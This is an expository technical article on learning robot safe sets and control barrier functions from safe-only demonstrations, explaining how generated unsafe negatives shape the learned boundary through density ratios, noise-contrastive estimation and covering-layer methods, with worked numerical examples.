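# Generating unsafe examples when the training data contain only safe behaviour

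## Why does learning a safe set require unsafe examples?

In robotics and control engineering, a safe set is a collection of states within which a machine can remain indefinitely without an accident. An engineer who knows this set can add software that overrides almost any controller, even an unreliable one, whenever the machine is about to leave the set. For simple machines, engineers can derive the set from the equations of motion. For harder ones, researchers train a neural network to recognise it from data, often collected while a human or automatic demonstrator operates the machine without mishap. A classifier normally learns to separate two classes from examples of both, but these data contain only safe examples. Researchers therefore usually generate artificial states, label them unsafe and add them to the training data.

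### A robot in a room

In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) tested their method on a circular robot with a 1-metre radius, driving around a 10-by-10-metre room with a 4-by-4-metre obstacle in the middle. They simulated the robot under random commands, in two-second runs of 100 readings each. They kept a run only if the robot never touched the obstacle and its centre never left the room. This gave them 5,000 collision-free runs, or half a million readings.

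The *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, here the two coordinates of its centre. (The network in the experiment saw only camera images from above and had to work out a state for itself, but positions are easier to follow.) The *action* $u$ is the controller's command, here a velocity. The *dynamics* give the change of state that follows from an action, and most work on this subject writes them as

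$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f(x)$ is the part that happens whatever the controller does, and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the action. For this robot $f$ is zero and $\dot{x}$ equals the command. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the *demonstration data* are all such pairs together.

The *failure set* contains the states that count as failures in themselves. The robot's centre must stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle, so the failure set inside the room is the obstacle plus a 1-metre margin around it, with rounded corners. It covers about 35 of the room's 100 square metres.

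### Unsafe before the crash

This robot can stop instantly at any moment, so every state outside the failure set is safe. This is not true of a car. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even though it has not hit anything yet. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes the same problem in adaptive cruise control, where a rule that requires only a minimum gap proportional to speed will accept a car that is closing too fast for full braking to preserve that gap.

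The *true safe set* therefore has to look ahead. It contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set for ever:

$$S_{\text{true}} = \{\,x_0 : \text{for some policy, } x(t) \text{ stays outside the failure set for all } t \ge 0\,\}.$$

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of the safe set, in which the policy must also cope with the worst possible disturbance, such as wind or friction. The "tube" in the title is the set of all states outside the true safe set, from which failure is inevitable.

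They also prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish failures from states that make failure certain. For example, one expert driving through a forest might try to avoid only the trees, while another also tries to avoid every state from which a crash is certain. Their best routes are the same, because any route that enters such a state ends in a tree. An observer who sees only safe driving therefore cannot tell where the trees are and where it is merely too late to brake. At most, the observer can hope to learn the true safe set, which contains the states from which a crash can still be avoided and depends on the particular car and its brakes.

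A recording without a collision can therefore still contain unsafe states. Castañeda and colleagues assume that their demonstrations contain no state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. Checking for collisions is enough to guarantee this for the room robot. Their second test used a simulated car in a corridor, where a five-second recording might end just before an unavoidable crash, so they collected the data by hand to exclude such recordings.

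### Barrier functions and safety filters

A *control barrier function*, or CBF, attaches a number $B(x)$ to every state, and the sign of the number says whether the state is in the set. It has to meet three conditions:

$$B(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the set,}$$
$$B(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside it,}$$
$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is an action } u \text{ with } \; \dot{B}(x,u) + \gamma(B(x)) \ge 0.$$

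Here $\dot{B}(x,u) = \nabla B(x)\,[f(x)+g(x)u]$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the action, and $\gamma$ is a strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. The third condition distinguishes a CBF from an ordinary classifier. Take $\gamma(B)=B$, and let $B$ be the gap in metres between the robot and a flat side of the obstacle. Then the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, at up to half a metre per second when it is half a metre away, and not at all when it is touching. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains that, under mild smoothness assumptions, a system that starts inside the set and always takes actions satisfying the third condition is guaranteed never to leave it. If noise pushes the system out, actions that satisfy the condition bring it back.

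A *safety filter* uses this to correct another controller. Given the command $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ that the controller wants to send, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\; \|u - \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(x)\,[f(x)+g(x)u] + \gamma(B(x)) \ge 0.$$

The filter finds the permitted action closest to the controller's command. If the robot is half a metre from the obstacle and the controller commands 3 metres per second straight at it and 1 metre per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Finding this action means solving a quadratic program, which a computer can do about a thousand times a second.

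Finding $B$ is the hard part. The gap to the obstacle works as $B$ for the room robot only because the robot can stop at once. It doesn't work for the car because no action changes the car's speed instantly, so the third condition fails. Ames and colleagues treat this as the case in which no controller can keep the system inside the allowed states, so the designer must find a smaller set within them. For complicated machines, nobody can write that smaller set down, so researchers try to learn it.

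### The training loss and the function that accepts everything

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, trained a neural network as a CBF by turning the three conditions into three penalties, and later methods have largely kept the form. Up to details, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \frac{w_s}{N_s}\sum_{x \text{ safe}} \big[\epsilon_s - B(x)\big]^+ + \frac{w_u}{N_u}\sum_{x \text{ unsafe}} \big[\epsilon_u + B(x)\big]^+ \\
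&+ \frac{w_a}{N_s}\sum_{(x,u) \text{ safe}} \big[\epsilon_a - \big(\dot{B}(x,u) + \gamma(B(x))\big)\big]^+ .
\end{aligned}$$

The notation $[z]^+$ means the larger of $z$ and zero, so a penalty vanishes once its condition holds with a margin $\epsilon$. The weights $w$ set the relative importance of the terms, and $N_s$ and $N_u$ are the sample counts. The first term raises $B$ on the demonstration data, the second lowers it on unsafe states, and the third pushes it to satisfy the barrier condition under the demonstrator's action at each recorded state.

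Suppose there are no unsafe states, and drop the second term. Let all the margins be 0.1, let $\gamma(B)=B$, and consider the function that equals 1 everywhere. The first term is zero because 1 exceeds 0.1. A constant has no gradient, so $\dot{B}=0$, and the third term is also zero because $0 + 1$ exceeds 0.1. The function fits perfectly, but it classifies every state in the room as safe, including all 35 square metres in which the robot has already collided. It is also useless as a safety filter, because the constraint is $0 + 1 \ge 0$ for any action and every command passes through unchanged.

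More demonstrations do not help, since the constant function fits ten million safe readings as well as it fits ten. A penalty on roughness does not help either, because no function is smoother than a constant. Only the second term pushes $B$ down anywhere. With that term included, a constant $c \geq 0$ has a loss of at least $w_u(\epsilon_u + c)$, and to achieve a lower loss the network must let $B$ fall somewhere between the demonstration data and the unsafe examples. Where it falls depends on where those examples lie.

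*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) measures the same ambiguity without neural networks, by counting the forbidden regions that fit the demonstrations. On a 5 by 5 grid, a demonstrator takes the shortest routes that avoid a hidden U-shaped region. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$ possible forbidden regions, about 34 million. One safe route cuts the number to 262,144, and four routes cut it to 256. Those 256 are all the combinations of the eight cells that no route crossed, ranging from all eight forbidden to none forbidden, the latter being the constant function's result. The paper then adds routes that can be inferred to be unsafe because the demonstrator would have preferred them had they been allowed, which leaves three candidates.

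Even with all three terms in the loss, training checks the conditions only at sampled points. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that even a loss of zero does not prove the function valid between those points.

### Why not record some failures?

Researchers can sometimes collect unsafe examples directly. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018) describes an earlier project in which Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta deliberately crashed a drone into the objects around it to learn which directions were safe to fly in. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) points out that in many applications failures occur during training anyway, and that not using them is a waste.

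A small drone is cheap, though, while crashing a car could hurt the people around it. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a study of robot arms, also notes that failure data may be hard to collect for every way in which a task can go wrong. Some failures are hard even to define. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which most drivers can avoid but few could define as a set of distances and speeds. Qadri and colleagues mention an off-road vehicle that should keep away from terrain that would flip it over. In cases like these, an engineer cannot label even simulated states as safe or unsafe, because there is no precise definition to label them by.

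### Three different sets

Without real failures in the data, an algorithm has to produce its own unsafe examples. A *generated negative* is a state that an algorithm makes or chooses and labels unsafe for training, whether or not it is truly unsafe. Most methods look for states that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the demonstration data, and treat them as unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues, for instance, use the states that would result from actions the demonstrator is unlikely to take.

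This problem involves three sets: the region where the data lie, the true safe set, and the *learned safe set*, which consists of the states that the trained function accepts. Accepting a truly unsafe state is a *false acceptance*, and rejecting a truly safe one is a *false rejection*. Robey and colleagues distinguish the three sets explicitly. They draw a small ball around each recorded state, require the union of the balls to lie among the states that are safe by geometry, and require the learned set to lie inside the union. If these requirements are met and the barrier condition holds throughout, there are no false acceptances, but every safe state outside the balls becomes a false rejection.

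Yang and Sibai show how much safe space a learned constraint can wrongly mark as unsafe, using a different method that also depends on where the expert went. Their robot can stop at any point, like the one in the room, so its true safe set is everything outside a circular obstacle of radius 1. The 150 expert training runs all headed across the middle of the area and clustered around the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but it also marked the open space further out, where there was nothing to hit.

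There is a reasonable case for treating states unlike the demonstrations as unsafe. The demonstrated states are known to be safe, and a learned controller is more likely to behave unexpectedly in states unlike its training data, so staying close to the data reduces the risk of both unsafe states and unexpected behaviour. But this assumes that the demonstrator avoided a region because it was dangerous, and that the measure of similarity tracks danger, so that a state close to the data is safe.

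Researchers who build failure detectors for robot arms have found that both assumptions can be wrong. Detectors based on these assumptions count any departure from successful runs as a failure, but *SAFE* (2025) objects that a task can be unfamiliar without the robot failing at it. According to *PREFAIL* (2026), such detectors also tend to raise the alarm too early in a run. *RoboMD* (2024) reports that many failures happen within the training distribution, where these detectors can miss them. This can happen when the state is incomplete. For example, a photograph of a parked car can look the same as one of a car at the same spot that is moving too fast to stop.

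How reliable the first assumption is depends on how the demonstrator behaved. The room robot moved at random and took half a million readings, an average of more than 7,000 per free square metre, so a square metre with no readings probably contains an obstacle. The corridor data come from 450 short runs controlled by a person, and Castañeda and colleagues describe them as much sparser and less diverse. A gap in those data may mark a wall or just a place the driver had no reason to go.

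## What does a classifier learn from generated negatives?

A network trained on demonstrations and generated negatives learns to compare how often the demonstrator visited a state with how often the algorithm placed a negative there. It accepts the state if the demonstrations outweigh the negatives. This comparison does not measure danger, so anything the network learns about danger beyond what the demonstrations show has to come from how the algorithm chooses the negatives.

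### The rule behind the boundary

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the demonstration data, and let $q(x)$ be the density of the *contrastive distribution*, from which the algorithm draws its negatives. Leave out the third term of the loss, which concerns actions, and suppose that the samples are unlimited and the network can represent any function. The remaining two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}(B) = \int \Big( w_s\, p(x)\,[\epsilon_s - B(x)]^+ + w_u\, q(x)\,[\epsilon_u + B(x)]^+ \Big)\, dx .$$

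Because $B$ can take a different value at every state, one can minimise the integrand separately at each $x$. Fix a state and raise $B(x)$ from a very low value. Below $-\epsilon_u$ only the first penalty is active, and the loss falls at the rate $w_s p(x)$. Above $\epsilon_s$ only the second is active, and the loss rises at the rate $w_u q(x)$. In between both are active, and the loss changes at the rate $w_u q(x) - w_s p(x)$. If $w_s p(x)$ is the larger, the loss keeps falling until $B(x) = \epsilon_s$, which is positive. If $w_u q(x)$ is the larger, the best value is $-\epsilon_u$. The best classifier therefore follows the rule

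$$\text{accept } x \iff w_s\,p(x) > w_u\,q(x) \iff \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} > \frac{w_u}{w_s}.$$

The boundary is a *level set* of the ratio $p/q$, the set of states where the ratio equals a fixed number. Where both densities are zero, the integrand is zero whatever the value of $B(x)$, so the data don't constrain the network there. The network extrapolates in a way that depends on its architecture, starting weights and smoothness.

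The rule also explains why wrong labels do not always cause classification errors. Suppose the room robot's readings covered the 65 free square metres evenly, and an algorithm scattered negatives evenly over all 100. About 65% of the negatives would be *mislabelled negatives*, safe states with an unsafe label. The ratio of safe density to negative density is $(1/65)/(1/100) \approx 1.54$ in free space and zero in the obstacle, so a classifier with equal weights labels every state correctly. If the engineer raises $w_u/w_s$ above 1.54, the classifier labels the whole room unsafe.

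### Uniform negatives find where the data are dense

When $q$ is uniform over a region of volume $V$, the rule becomes $p(x) > w_u/(w_s V)$. The classifier accepts the states that the demonstrator visited often enough, and statisticians call this set a density level set. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) analyses this case for problems such as spotting unusual engine vibrations. Practitioners were already adding artificial samples as a heuristic. The paper proves that, with the weights set to match the chosen density level, a classifier's error approaches the best possible value exactly when its accepted set approaches the level set. It also gives a support vector machine (a classifier usually trained on the hinge loss) whose error approaches that value as the data grow. The guarantee covers only negatives drawn from the chosen reference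 distribution, and according to the paper, other sampling plans can give poor results.

One experiment by Steinwart and colleagues used 16 months of network traffic from a single computer, in 11,664 hourly records of twelve features each, with negatives drawn from a uniform distribution. Their new classifier did about as well as a mixture of Gaussian densities and much better than a one-class support vector machine, which trains without negatives. These scores measured how well each method found the dense region, not how well it found intrusions. Steinwart and colleagues stress that a classifier can solve the density problem almost perfectly and still separate the real classes badly if the reference distribution or the density level is wrong for them.

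Whether negatives are uniform also depends on the coordinates used. Suppose a car's speed ranges from 0 to 40 metres per second. Negatives spread evenly over speed fall below 20 metres per second half the time, but negatives spread evenly over kinetic energy do so only a quarter of the time, and the two choices produce different learned safe sets. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that any one-to-one change of coordinates preserves the density ratio, because the correction factors cancel. But a distribution that is uniform in the new coordinates is a different $q$. When a network works out its own state from camera images, no set of coordinates is the natural one, and Castañeda and colleagues mention this difficulty as a reason for generating negatives through actions instead.

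### Logistic loss and noise-contrastive estimation

The boundary does not depend on the hinge loss. Replace the two penalties with the logistic loss, so that the integrand becomes

$$w_s\,p(x)\log\!\big(1+e^{-B(x)}\big) + w_u\,q(x)\log\!\big(1+e^{B(x)}\big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $B(x)$ to zero gives

$$B^*(x) = \log \frac{w_s\,p(x)}{w_u\,q(x)} .$$

This function is zero on the same boundary as before, but elsewhere its value now reflects the relative density of demonstrations and negatives. With equal weights, $B^*(x)=2$ means that demonstrations are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as dense at $x$ as negatives. Anyone who knows the formula for $q$ can multiply this ratio by $q(x)$ to recover $p(x)$. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced this method, called *noise-contrastive estimation*, to fit probability models whose normalising constant is impractical to compute. The classifier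 learns that constant along with the other parameters.

Gutmann and Hirayama (2012), in *Bregman divergence as general framework to estimate unnormalized statistical models*, showed that the logistic loss is one of a large family of losses, one for each suitable convex function, and that the density ratio minimises all of them. Statisticians are still extending the family, as in *Parameter Estimation for Unnormalized Discrete Models via Empirically Localized Deformed Bregman Divergence* (2026). Gutmann and Hirayama also note that estimating a density requires knowing the whole ratio, while classifying with the fewest errors requires knowing only where it crosses the threshold.

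A barrier function $B$ needs to change gradually between safe and unsafe states because the safety filter uses its gradient. The function that minimises the two hinge terms is a step, flat on both sides of the boundary, so any useful slope has to come from the smoothness of the network and the third term of the loss.

In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) require $q$ to be positive wherever $p$ is, because one cannot infer the data density in a region without negatives. They give the example of a density on the positive numbers, which cannot be inferred from noise on the negative numbers. Engineers often break this condition on purpose when they generate negatives for safe sets, because they want the negatives to lie away from the demonstrations.

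### Three placements on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a line and is safe between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The demonstrator stays between $-1$ and $1$ and visits every part of that interval equally often, so $p = 0.5$ there and zero elsewhere.

If the negatives are spread evenly between 5 and 10 on both sides, all of them are truly unsafe and every label is correct. But the gap between 1 and 5 contains no data or negatives, so a boundary anywhere in it gives the same minimal loss. A boundary at 4.9 gives a learned safe set 9.8 units long, of which 6.8 are unsafe. Larger samples and different class weights do not change the gap, and neither does the third term of the loss, which any flat positive function satisfies.

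The network's smoothness then decides. If $B$ has to fall from $\epsilon_s$ at 1 to $-\epsilon_u$ at 5, the gentlest possible descent is a straight line, which crosses zero at

$$1 + \frac{4\,\epsilon_s}{\epsilon_s+\epsilon_u}.$$

With equal margins, the learned boundary falls at 3 instead of the correct 1.5, so half of the learned safe set is unsafe. To move the boundary to 1.5, an engineer would have to make the unsafe margin $\epsilon_u$ seven times the safe margin $\epsilon_s$, and the data give no basis for choosing that ratio. The generated negatives are *easy negatives*, which lie so far from the demonstrations that they barely constrain the boundary.

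If the negatives lie between 1.1 and 1.3 on each side, they constrain the boundary tightly, but every one of them is mislabelled. The best classifier must cross zero between 1 and 1.1, and if it stays negative further out, it rejects between 27% and 33% of the true safe set. It still fits the training data perfectly, so the mistake doesn't show up in the training error. Class weights cannot fix this, because the data and the negatives do not overlap, which makes their density ratio either zero or infinite at every sampled state. Beyond 1.3, the training examples again do not constrain the classifier, so a network could rise back above zero at 1.6 and accept unsafe states there without any increase in the loss.

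A third method copies demonstrated states and adds random noise to them. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the contrastive density is

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(2(x+1)\big)-\Phi\big(2(x-1)\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. About 80% of the negatives fall back inside $[-1,1]$, among the demonstrations, and another 16% fall in the safe strips between 1 and 1.5. Only 4% are truly unsafe. Yet with equal weights the classifier still accepts exactly $[-1,1]$, because $q$ is at most 0.477 there and $p$ is 0.5. Outside the interval, $p$ is zero and the negatives win however few they are.

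In all three cases, the strips between 1 and 1.5 are safe, but the demonstrator never went there, so $p$ is zero and accepting them can never reduce the loss. An algorithm can at most avoid placing negatives there, and whether the network then accepts the strips depends on how it extrapolates. Negatives that begin at 2, for example, would put the straight-line crossing at exactly 1.5, but only someone who already knew where the safe region ends would have a reason to choose 2.

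### What the class weights change

With added noise, equal weights leave little room for error at the centre of the interval, where the ratio $p/q$ is only 1.05, compared with 2 at the edges. The ratio is lower at the centre because points arrive from both sides to replace those that noise carries away, whereas at an edge they arrive from only one side.

When the weight ratio $w_u/w_s$ is 1.1, the classifier rejects every state with $|x|$ below about 0.32, which are the states furthest from any danger. It accepts only two separate strips, one at each end of the demonstrated interval. A safety filter built on this function would therefore treat a robot at the centre as outside the safe set. Above a ratio of 2, the classifier rejects everything. Lowering the ratio below 1 does not make it accept any states outside the interval, because there are no demonstrations there to outweigh the negatives.

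When data thin out gradually, as real data usually do, the weights do move the outer boundary. A higher $w_u$ shrinks the learned safe set towards the most visited states, and a lower $w_u$ extends it into states the demonstrator rarely reached.

Weighting demonstrations and negatives equally can fail even when the code is correct, because training sets are finite. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 noisy copies as negatives, the expected counts within 0.1 of the centre are 100 and about 95, but each varies by roughly 10 from one training set to the next. In more than a third of training sets, the negatives outnumber the demonstrations there. A smooth network averages over a wider region and may be unaffected, but a very flexible one can classify a patch in the middle of the demonstrations as unsafe.

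The number of negatives can implicitly change the weighting of the loss. Each term in the loss used here is an average, so extra negatives only make the estimate more precise. Summing the penalties instead gives ten negatives per demonstration the same effect as $w_u/w_s = 10$, and in the example the classifier then rejects everything. Noise-contrastive estimation corrects for the number of noise samples per data point when recovering the density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend using as many noise samples as the computer can handle, and in one of their simulations, going from one to ten per data point reduced the mean squared error by 53%. This advice can mislead when applied to a safe-set classifier that uses only the sign of $B$, because the classifier doesn't correct for the number of negatives.

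### Why engineers want negatives close to the data

With one state variable, a few hundred scattered negatives will include some near any boundary, but this stops being true as the number of variables grows. Suppose the demonstrations fill a box from $-1$ to $1$ in every coordinate, and the negatives are uniform from $-2$ to $2$. With one coordinate, 5% of the negatives fall just outside the data, between 1 and 1.1 in absolute value. With ten coordinates, only about 16 negatives in 10,000 fall outside the data but within 1.1 in every direction, and nearly all the others are further away.

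Distant negatives also stop contributing early in training. A negative has no effect under the hinge loss once $B$ at that point is below $-\epsilon_u$, whereas its influence under the logistic loss shrinks without reaching zero. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) shows that noise-contrastive estimation multiplies each sample's contribution to the gradient by a factor below one. This keeps training stable, but the factor is close to zero for negatives that the classifier already recognises easily, falling below 0.001 at $B=-7$.

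Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, used 10,000 samples to train a classifier with one adjustable parameter to distinguish an extremely narrow bell curve from a broad one. The classifier could represent the true ratio of the two densities exactly, yet the fitted parameter was far off, because a classifier can separate two very different distributions almost perfectly even with a poor estimate of their ratio. They call this problem the *density chasm*. In their experiments it appeared once the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, exceeded about 20 nats. At 20 nats, a typical data point is nearly half a billion times as probable under one distribution as under the other.

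Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_m$ that gradually turns the data into the noise. A separate classifier compares each neighbouring pair, and the product of the estimated ratios gives the one they want:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)} .$$

Each comparison is harder than the original one, so the classifier learns more from it. In the bell-curve problem, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than the single classifier was with 100,000. For the robot on a line, with negatives between 5 and 10, a chain would fill the gap with intermediate samples. These would fix the boundary at 1, where the data end, even though the robot is safe up to 1.5.

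Castañeda and colleagues also think negatives should stay close to the data, and cite Gutmann and Hirayama for this. Gutmann and Hirayama prove a limiting case, in which learning to tell data from very slightly perturbed copies amounts to *score matching*, a method that fits the gradient of the log density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the practical advice in their longer paper, where they argue that if the noise is too different from the data, the task may be too easy to require learning much about the data's structure. To support this, they work out the ideal case $q = p$. The error variance of the fitted parameters is then twice the theoretical minimum with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten.

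For learning a safe set, however, $q=p$ is useless. The ratio is 1 everywhere, so with equal weights the hinge loss is the same for every function with values between $-\epsilon_u$ and $\epsilon_s$, and with unequal weights the classifier either accepts all the data or rejects all of it. Density estimation can use such negatives because the formula for $q$ is known, so a ratio of 1 means that $p$ has the same formula. Its labels are also never wrong, because "noise" means only that a sample was drawn from $q$, which is true even if the sample lands among the data. A generated negative, however, is labelled unsafe, and the closer it lies to the demonstrations, the less likely that label is to be correct. In the noisy-copy example, 96% of the negatives are mislabelled at a standard deviation of 0.5, 53% at 2 and 23% at 5. One attempt at a compromise is to place negatives in a layer at a chosen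 distance from the data.

### The best noise for estimating a density

Even within density estimation, the best noise is not a copy of the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, looked for the contrastive distribution that minimises the error of the fitted parameters. When nearly all samples are noise, or when the noise is almost identical to the data, they proved that the best choice is

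$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,\|g(x)\| ,$$

where $g(x)$ is the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes with the parameters, and the norm weights the parameters by how precisely the data determine them. The best noise is concentrated where data are common and where a small change in the parameters would alter the density most.

For a bell curve centred on zero with unknown variance $\theta$, the optimal noise is $q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,|x^2-\theta|$. Its density is zero one standard deviation from the centre and is concentrated in the middle and further out. If the noise must also be a bell curve, and there are as many noise samples as data points, its best variance is 3.84 times that of the data, or nearly twice the standard deviation. The common split of half data and half noise is optimal when the two distributions are equal, but the best share of noise was generally lower in the other cases examined.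 A follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), reports that the formula also works well far from the limits in which it was derived.

These results do not show how to choose negatives for learning a safe set. Computing $q^*$ requires the density being estimated, as Chehab and colleagues acknowledge, and their measure of error concerns the parameters of $p$, with no penalty for accepting an unsafe state. By analogy, the most informative negatives for a safe set would lie wherever the true boundary might be, but an engineer is least able to guess the labels of those states.

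### Correcting for mislabelled negatives

A similar problem occurs in *contrastive learning*, which trains an image network to give similar descriptions to two versions of the same picture and different descriptions to other pictures, chosen at random as negatives. Some of these negatives show the same kind of object as the original. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this without identifying them. It treats the negatives as a mixture in which a fraction $\tau$ belong to the original picture's class, then estimates the same-class part and subtracts it. The correction raised accuracy on one image benchmark, STL10, by 4.26%. On control tasks the gains were less consistent. With $\tau=0.1$, the average score rose from 310 to 364 on one task but fell from 918 to 868 on another, where results varied widely between runs.

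For a safe set, the same step would treat the mislabelled negatives as if they were distributed like the demonstrations. It replaces $q$ by $(q-\tau p)/(1-\tau)$, and the rule becomes

$$\text{accept } x \iff w_s\,p(x) > w_u\,\frac{q(x)-\tau p(x)}{1-\tau}.$$

For the noisy copies with $w_u/w_s = 1.1$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the correction lowers the right-hand side at the centre to 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the data (taking $w_s=1$), so the classifier accepts the middle of the interval again. Near the edges the corrected density is negative, and an implementation has to clip it at zero, much as Chuang and colleagues put a lower limit on their estimate. But between 1 and 1.5 there are no demonstrations to subtract, so the classifier still rejects those safe states. The method works for images because the same-class examples represent their whole class, but demonstrations represent only the part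 of the safe set that the demonstrator visited.

Combining the correction with closer negatives can help. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) favours negatives that are hard for the network to distinguish from the original picture. On STL10, using these hard negatives with the correction gave the highest accuracy, while either one alone gave similar, lower accuracy.

*I-Con* (2025) suggests a simpler approach, which leaves the network's output alone and puts the uncertainty into the training labels. For a safe set, one could count each negative as safe with probability $\alpha$ and unsafe with probability $1-\alpha$. Working through the hinge loss again gives

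$$\text{accept } x \iff w_s\,p(x) > (1-2\alpha)\,w_u\,q(x),$$

so softer labels have the same effect on the boundary as a lower weight on the negatives. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a weight ratio of 1.1 acts like 0.99, which is enough to restore the centre of the interval. For any $\alpha$ below one half, the classifier still rejects the strips between 1 and 1.5, where the negatives are the only examples it has.

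## How are negatives placed in a layer around the demonstrations?

One method is to surround the demonstrations with a thin layer of negatives. Robey and colleagues proved that if the negatives fill this layer densely enough, the learned safe set cannot extend into it. The proof holds whether or not the states in the layer are dangerous, and in their main worked example none of them are. The number of negatives needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Members of the same group later relabelled some of the demonstrations instead of sampling new states.

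### From balls to a layer

Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius $r$ around each demonstrated state. Let $D$ be the union of these balls. The layer consists of the states outside $D$ but within a distance $\sigma$ of its edge. An algorithm fills the layer with samples, on a grid or at random, and labels them all unsafe. It does not need to find actions for these samples, because the third term of the loss applies only to the demonstrations.

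For the robot on a line, whose demonstrator covers the interval from $-1$ to $1$, setting $r = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ puts the negatives between $1.1$ and $1.3$ and between $-1.3$ and $-1.1$. These are the negatives that constrained the boundary tightly but let the network's output become positive again at $1.6$. Robey and colleagues rule this out by defining a state as accepted only if it lies in $D$ or in the layer. This is reasonable for a robot that starts among the demonstrations, because it moves continuously and would have to cross the layer to reach $1.6$. But a safety filter that checks only the sign of $B$ could treat a robot switched on at $1.6$ as safe, so in practice it should also check the distance to the demonstrations.

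### How dense must the negatives be?

Training can make $B$ negative at every sample and still leave it positive somewhere between samples. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of $B$ limits how far it can rise there, because the values of $B$ at two states a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$.

Suppose that every state in the layer lies within a distance $\delta$ of some negative, and that training has brought $B$ down to $-\epsilon_u$ or lower at every negative. Take any state $x$ in the layer and let $x_i$ be the nearest negative. Then

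$$B(x) \;\le\; B(x_i) + L\,\|x - x_i\| \;\le\; -\epsilon_u + L\,\delta ,$$

and the right-hand side is below zero whenever

$$\delta < \frac{\epsilon_u}{L}.$$

The covering condition requires every point in the layer to be within a distance $\delta$ of a negative. At each negative, $B$ is at most $-\epsilon_u$, and it cannot rise to zero within that distance. If the condition holds, $B$ is negative throughout the layer, so the learned safe set lies inside $D$.

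By the same reasoning, if training achieves $B \ge \epsilon_s$ at a demonstrated state and $r \le \epsilon_s/L$, the learned safe set includes the whole ball around that state. Similarly, if the barrier condition holds with margin $\epsilon_a$ under the demonstrator's action at each recorded state, and $r$ is small enough, the condition holds throughout $D$. When all three guarantees hold, the system can remain in the learned safe set indefinitely.

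A test that accepts every state in $D$ can still accept unsafe ones. The car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, so a recording of it 26 metres from the wall is safe. But a ball of radius 2 around that state includes the same car at 24.5 metres, where a crash is certain. For containment to be enough, every ball would have to lie inside the true safe set. Robey and colleagues only require the balls to avoid the failure set. The barrier condition then rules out doomed states, because no function can satisfy it throughout a set that contains one. An engineer can keep the balls out of the failure set by shrinking $r$ or by leaving out recordings close to a failure, but only if the failure set is known. An obstacle's position is usually known, but for tailgating the engineer has to guess $r$.

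Because $L$ is a property of the trained function, it is unknown when the samples are chosen. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network. Simple upper bounds are easy to compute but very loose. Robey and colleagues therefore suggest training first, then estimating $L$, and adjusting the settings and retraining if the conditions fail.

### Dropping the safe examples next to the layer

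The covering condition favours a function that changes slowly, but the labels can force it to change fast. At the edge of $D$, a demonstrated state and a negative can be as little as $r + \delta$ apart, or even closer. Between them $B$ has to fall from $\epsilon_s$ to $-\epsilon_u$, which requires

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon_s+\epsilon_u}{r+\delta}.$$

If this exceeds $\epsilon_u/\delta$, no function can satisfy both requirements.

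Robey and colleagues resolve the conflict with a buffer. They choose a value of $L$ that the covering condition allows, and stop requiring $B \ge \epsilon_s$ at any demonstrated state that is closer to a negative than

$$b = \frac{\epsilon_s+\epsilon_u}{L}.$$

The function can then fall gradually across the buffer. Only the first term of the loss excludes the states in the buffer. The third term uses their recorded actions, so the network still learns how the demonstrator moved there.

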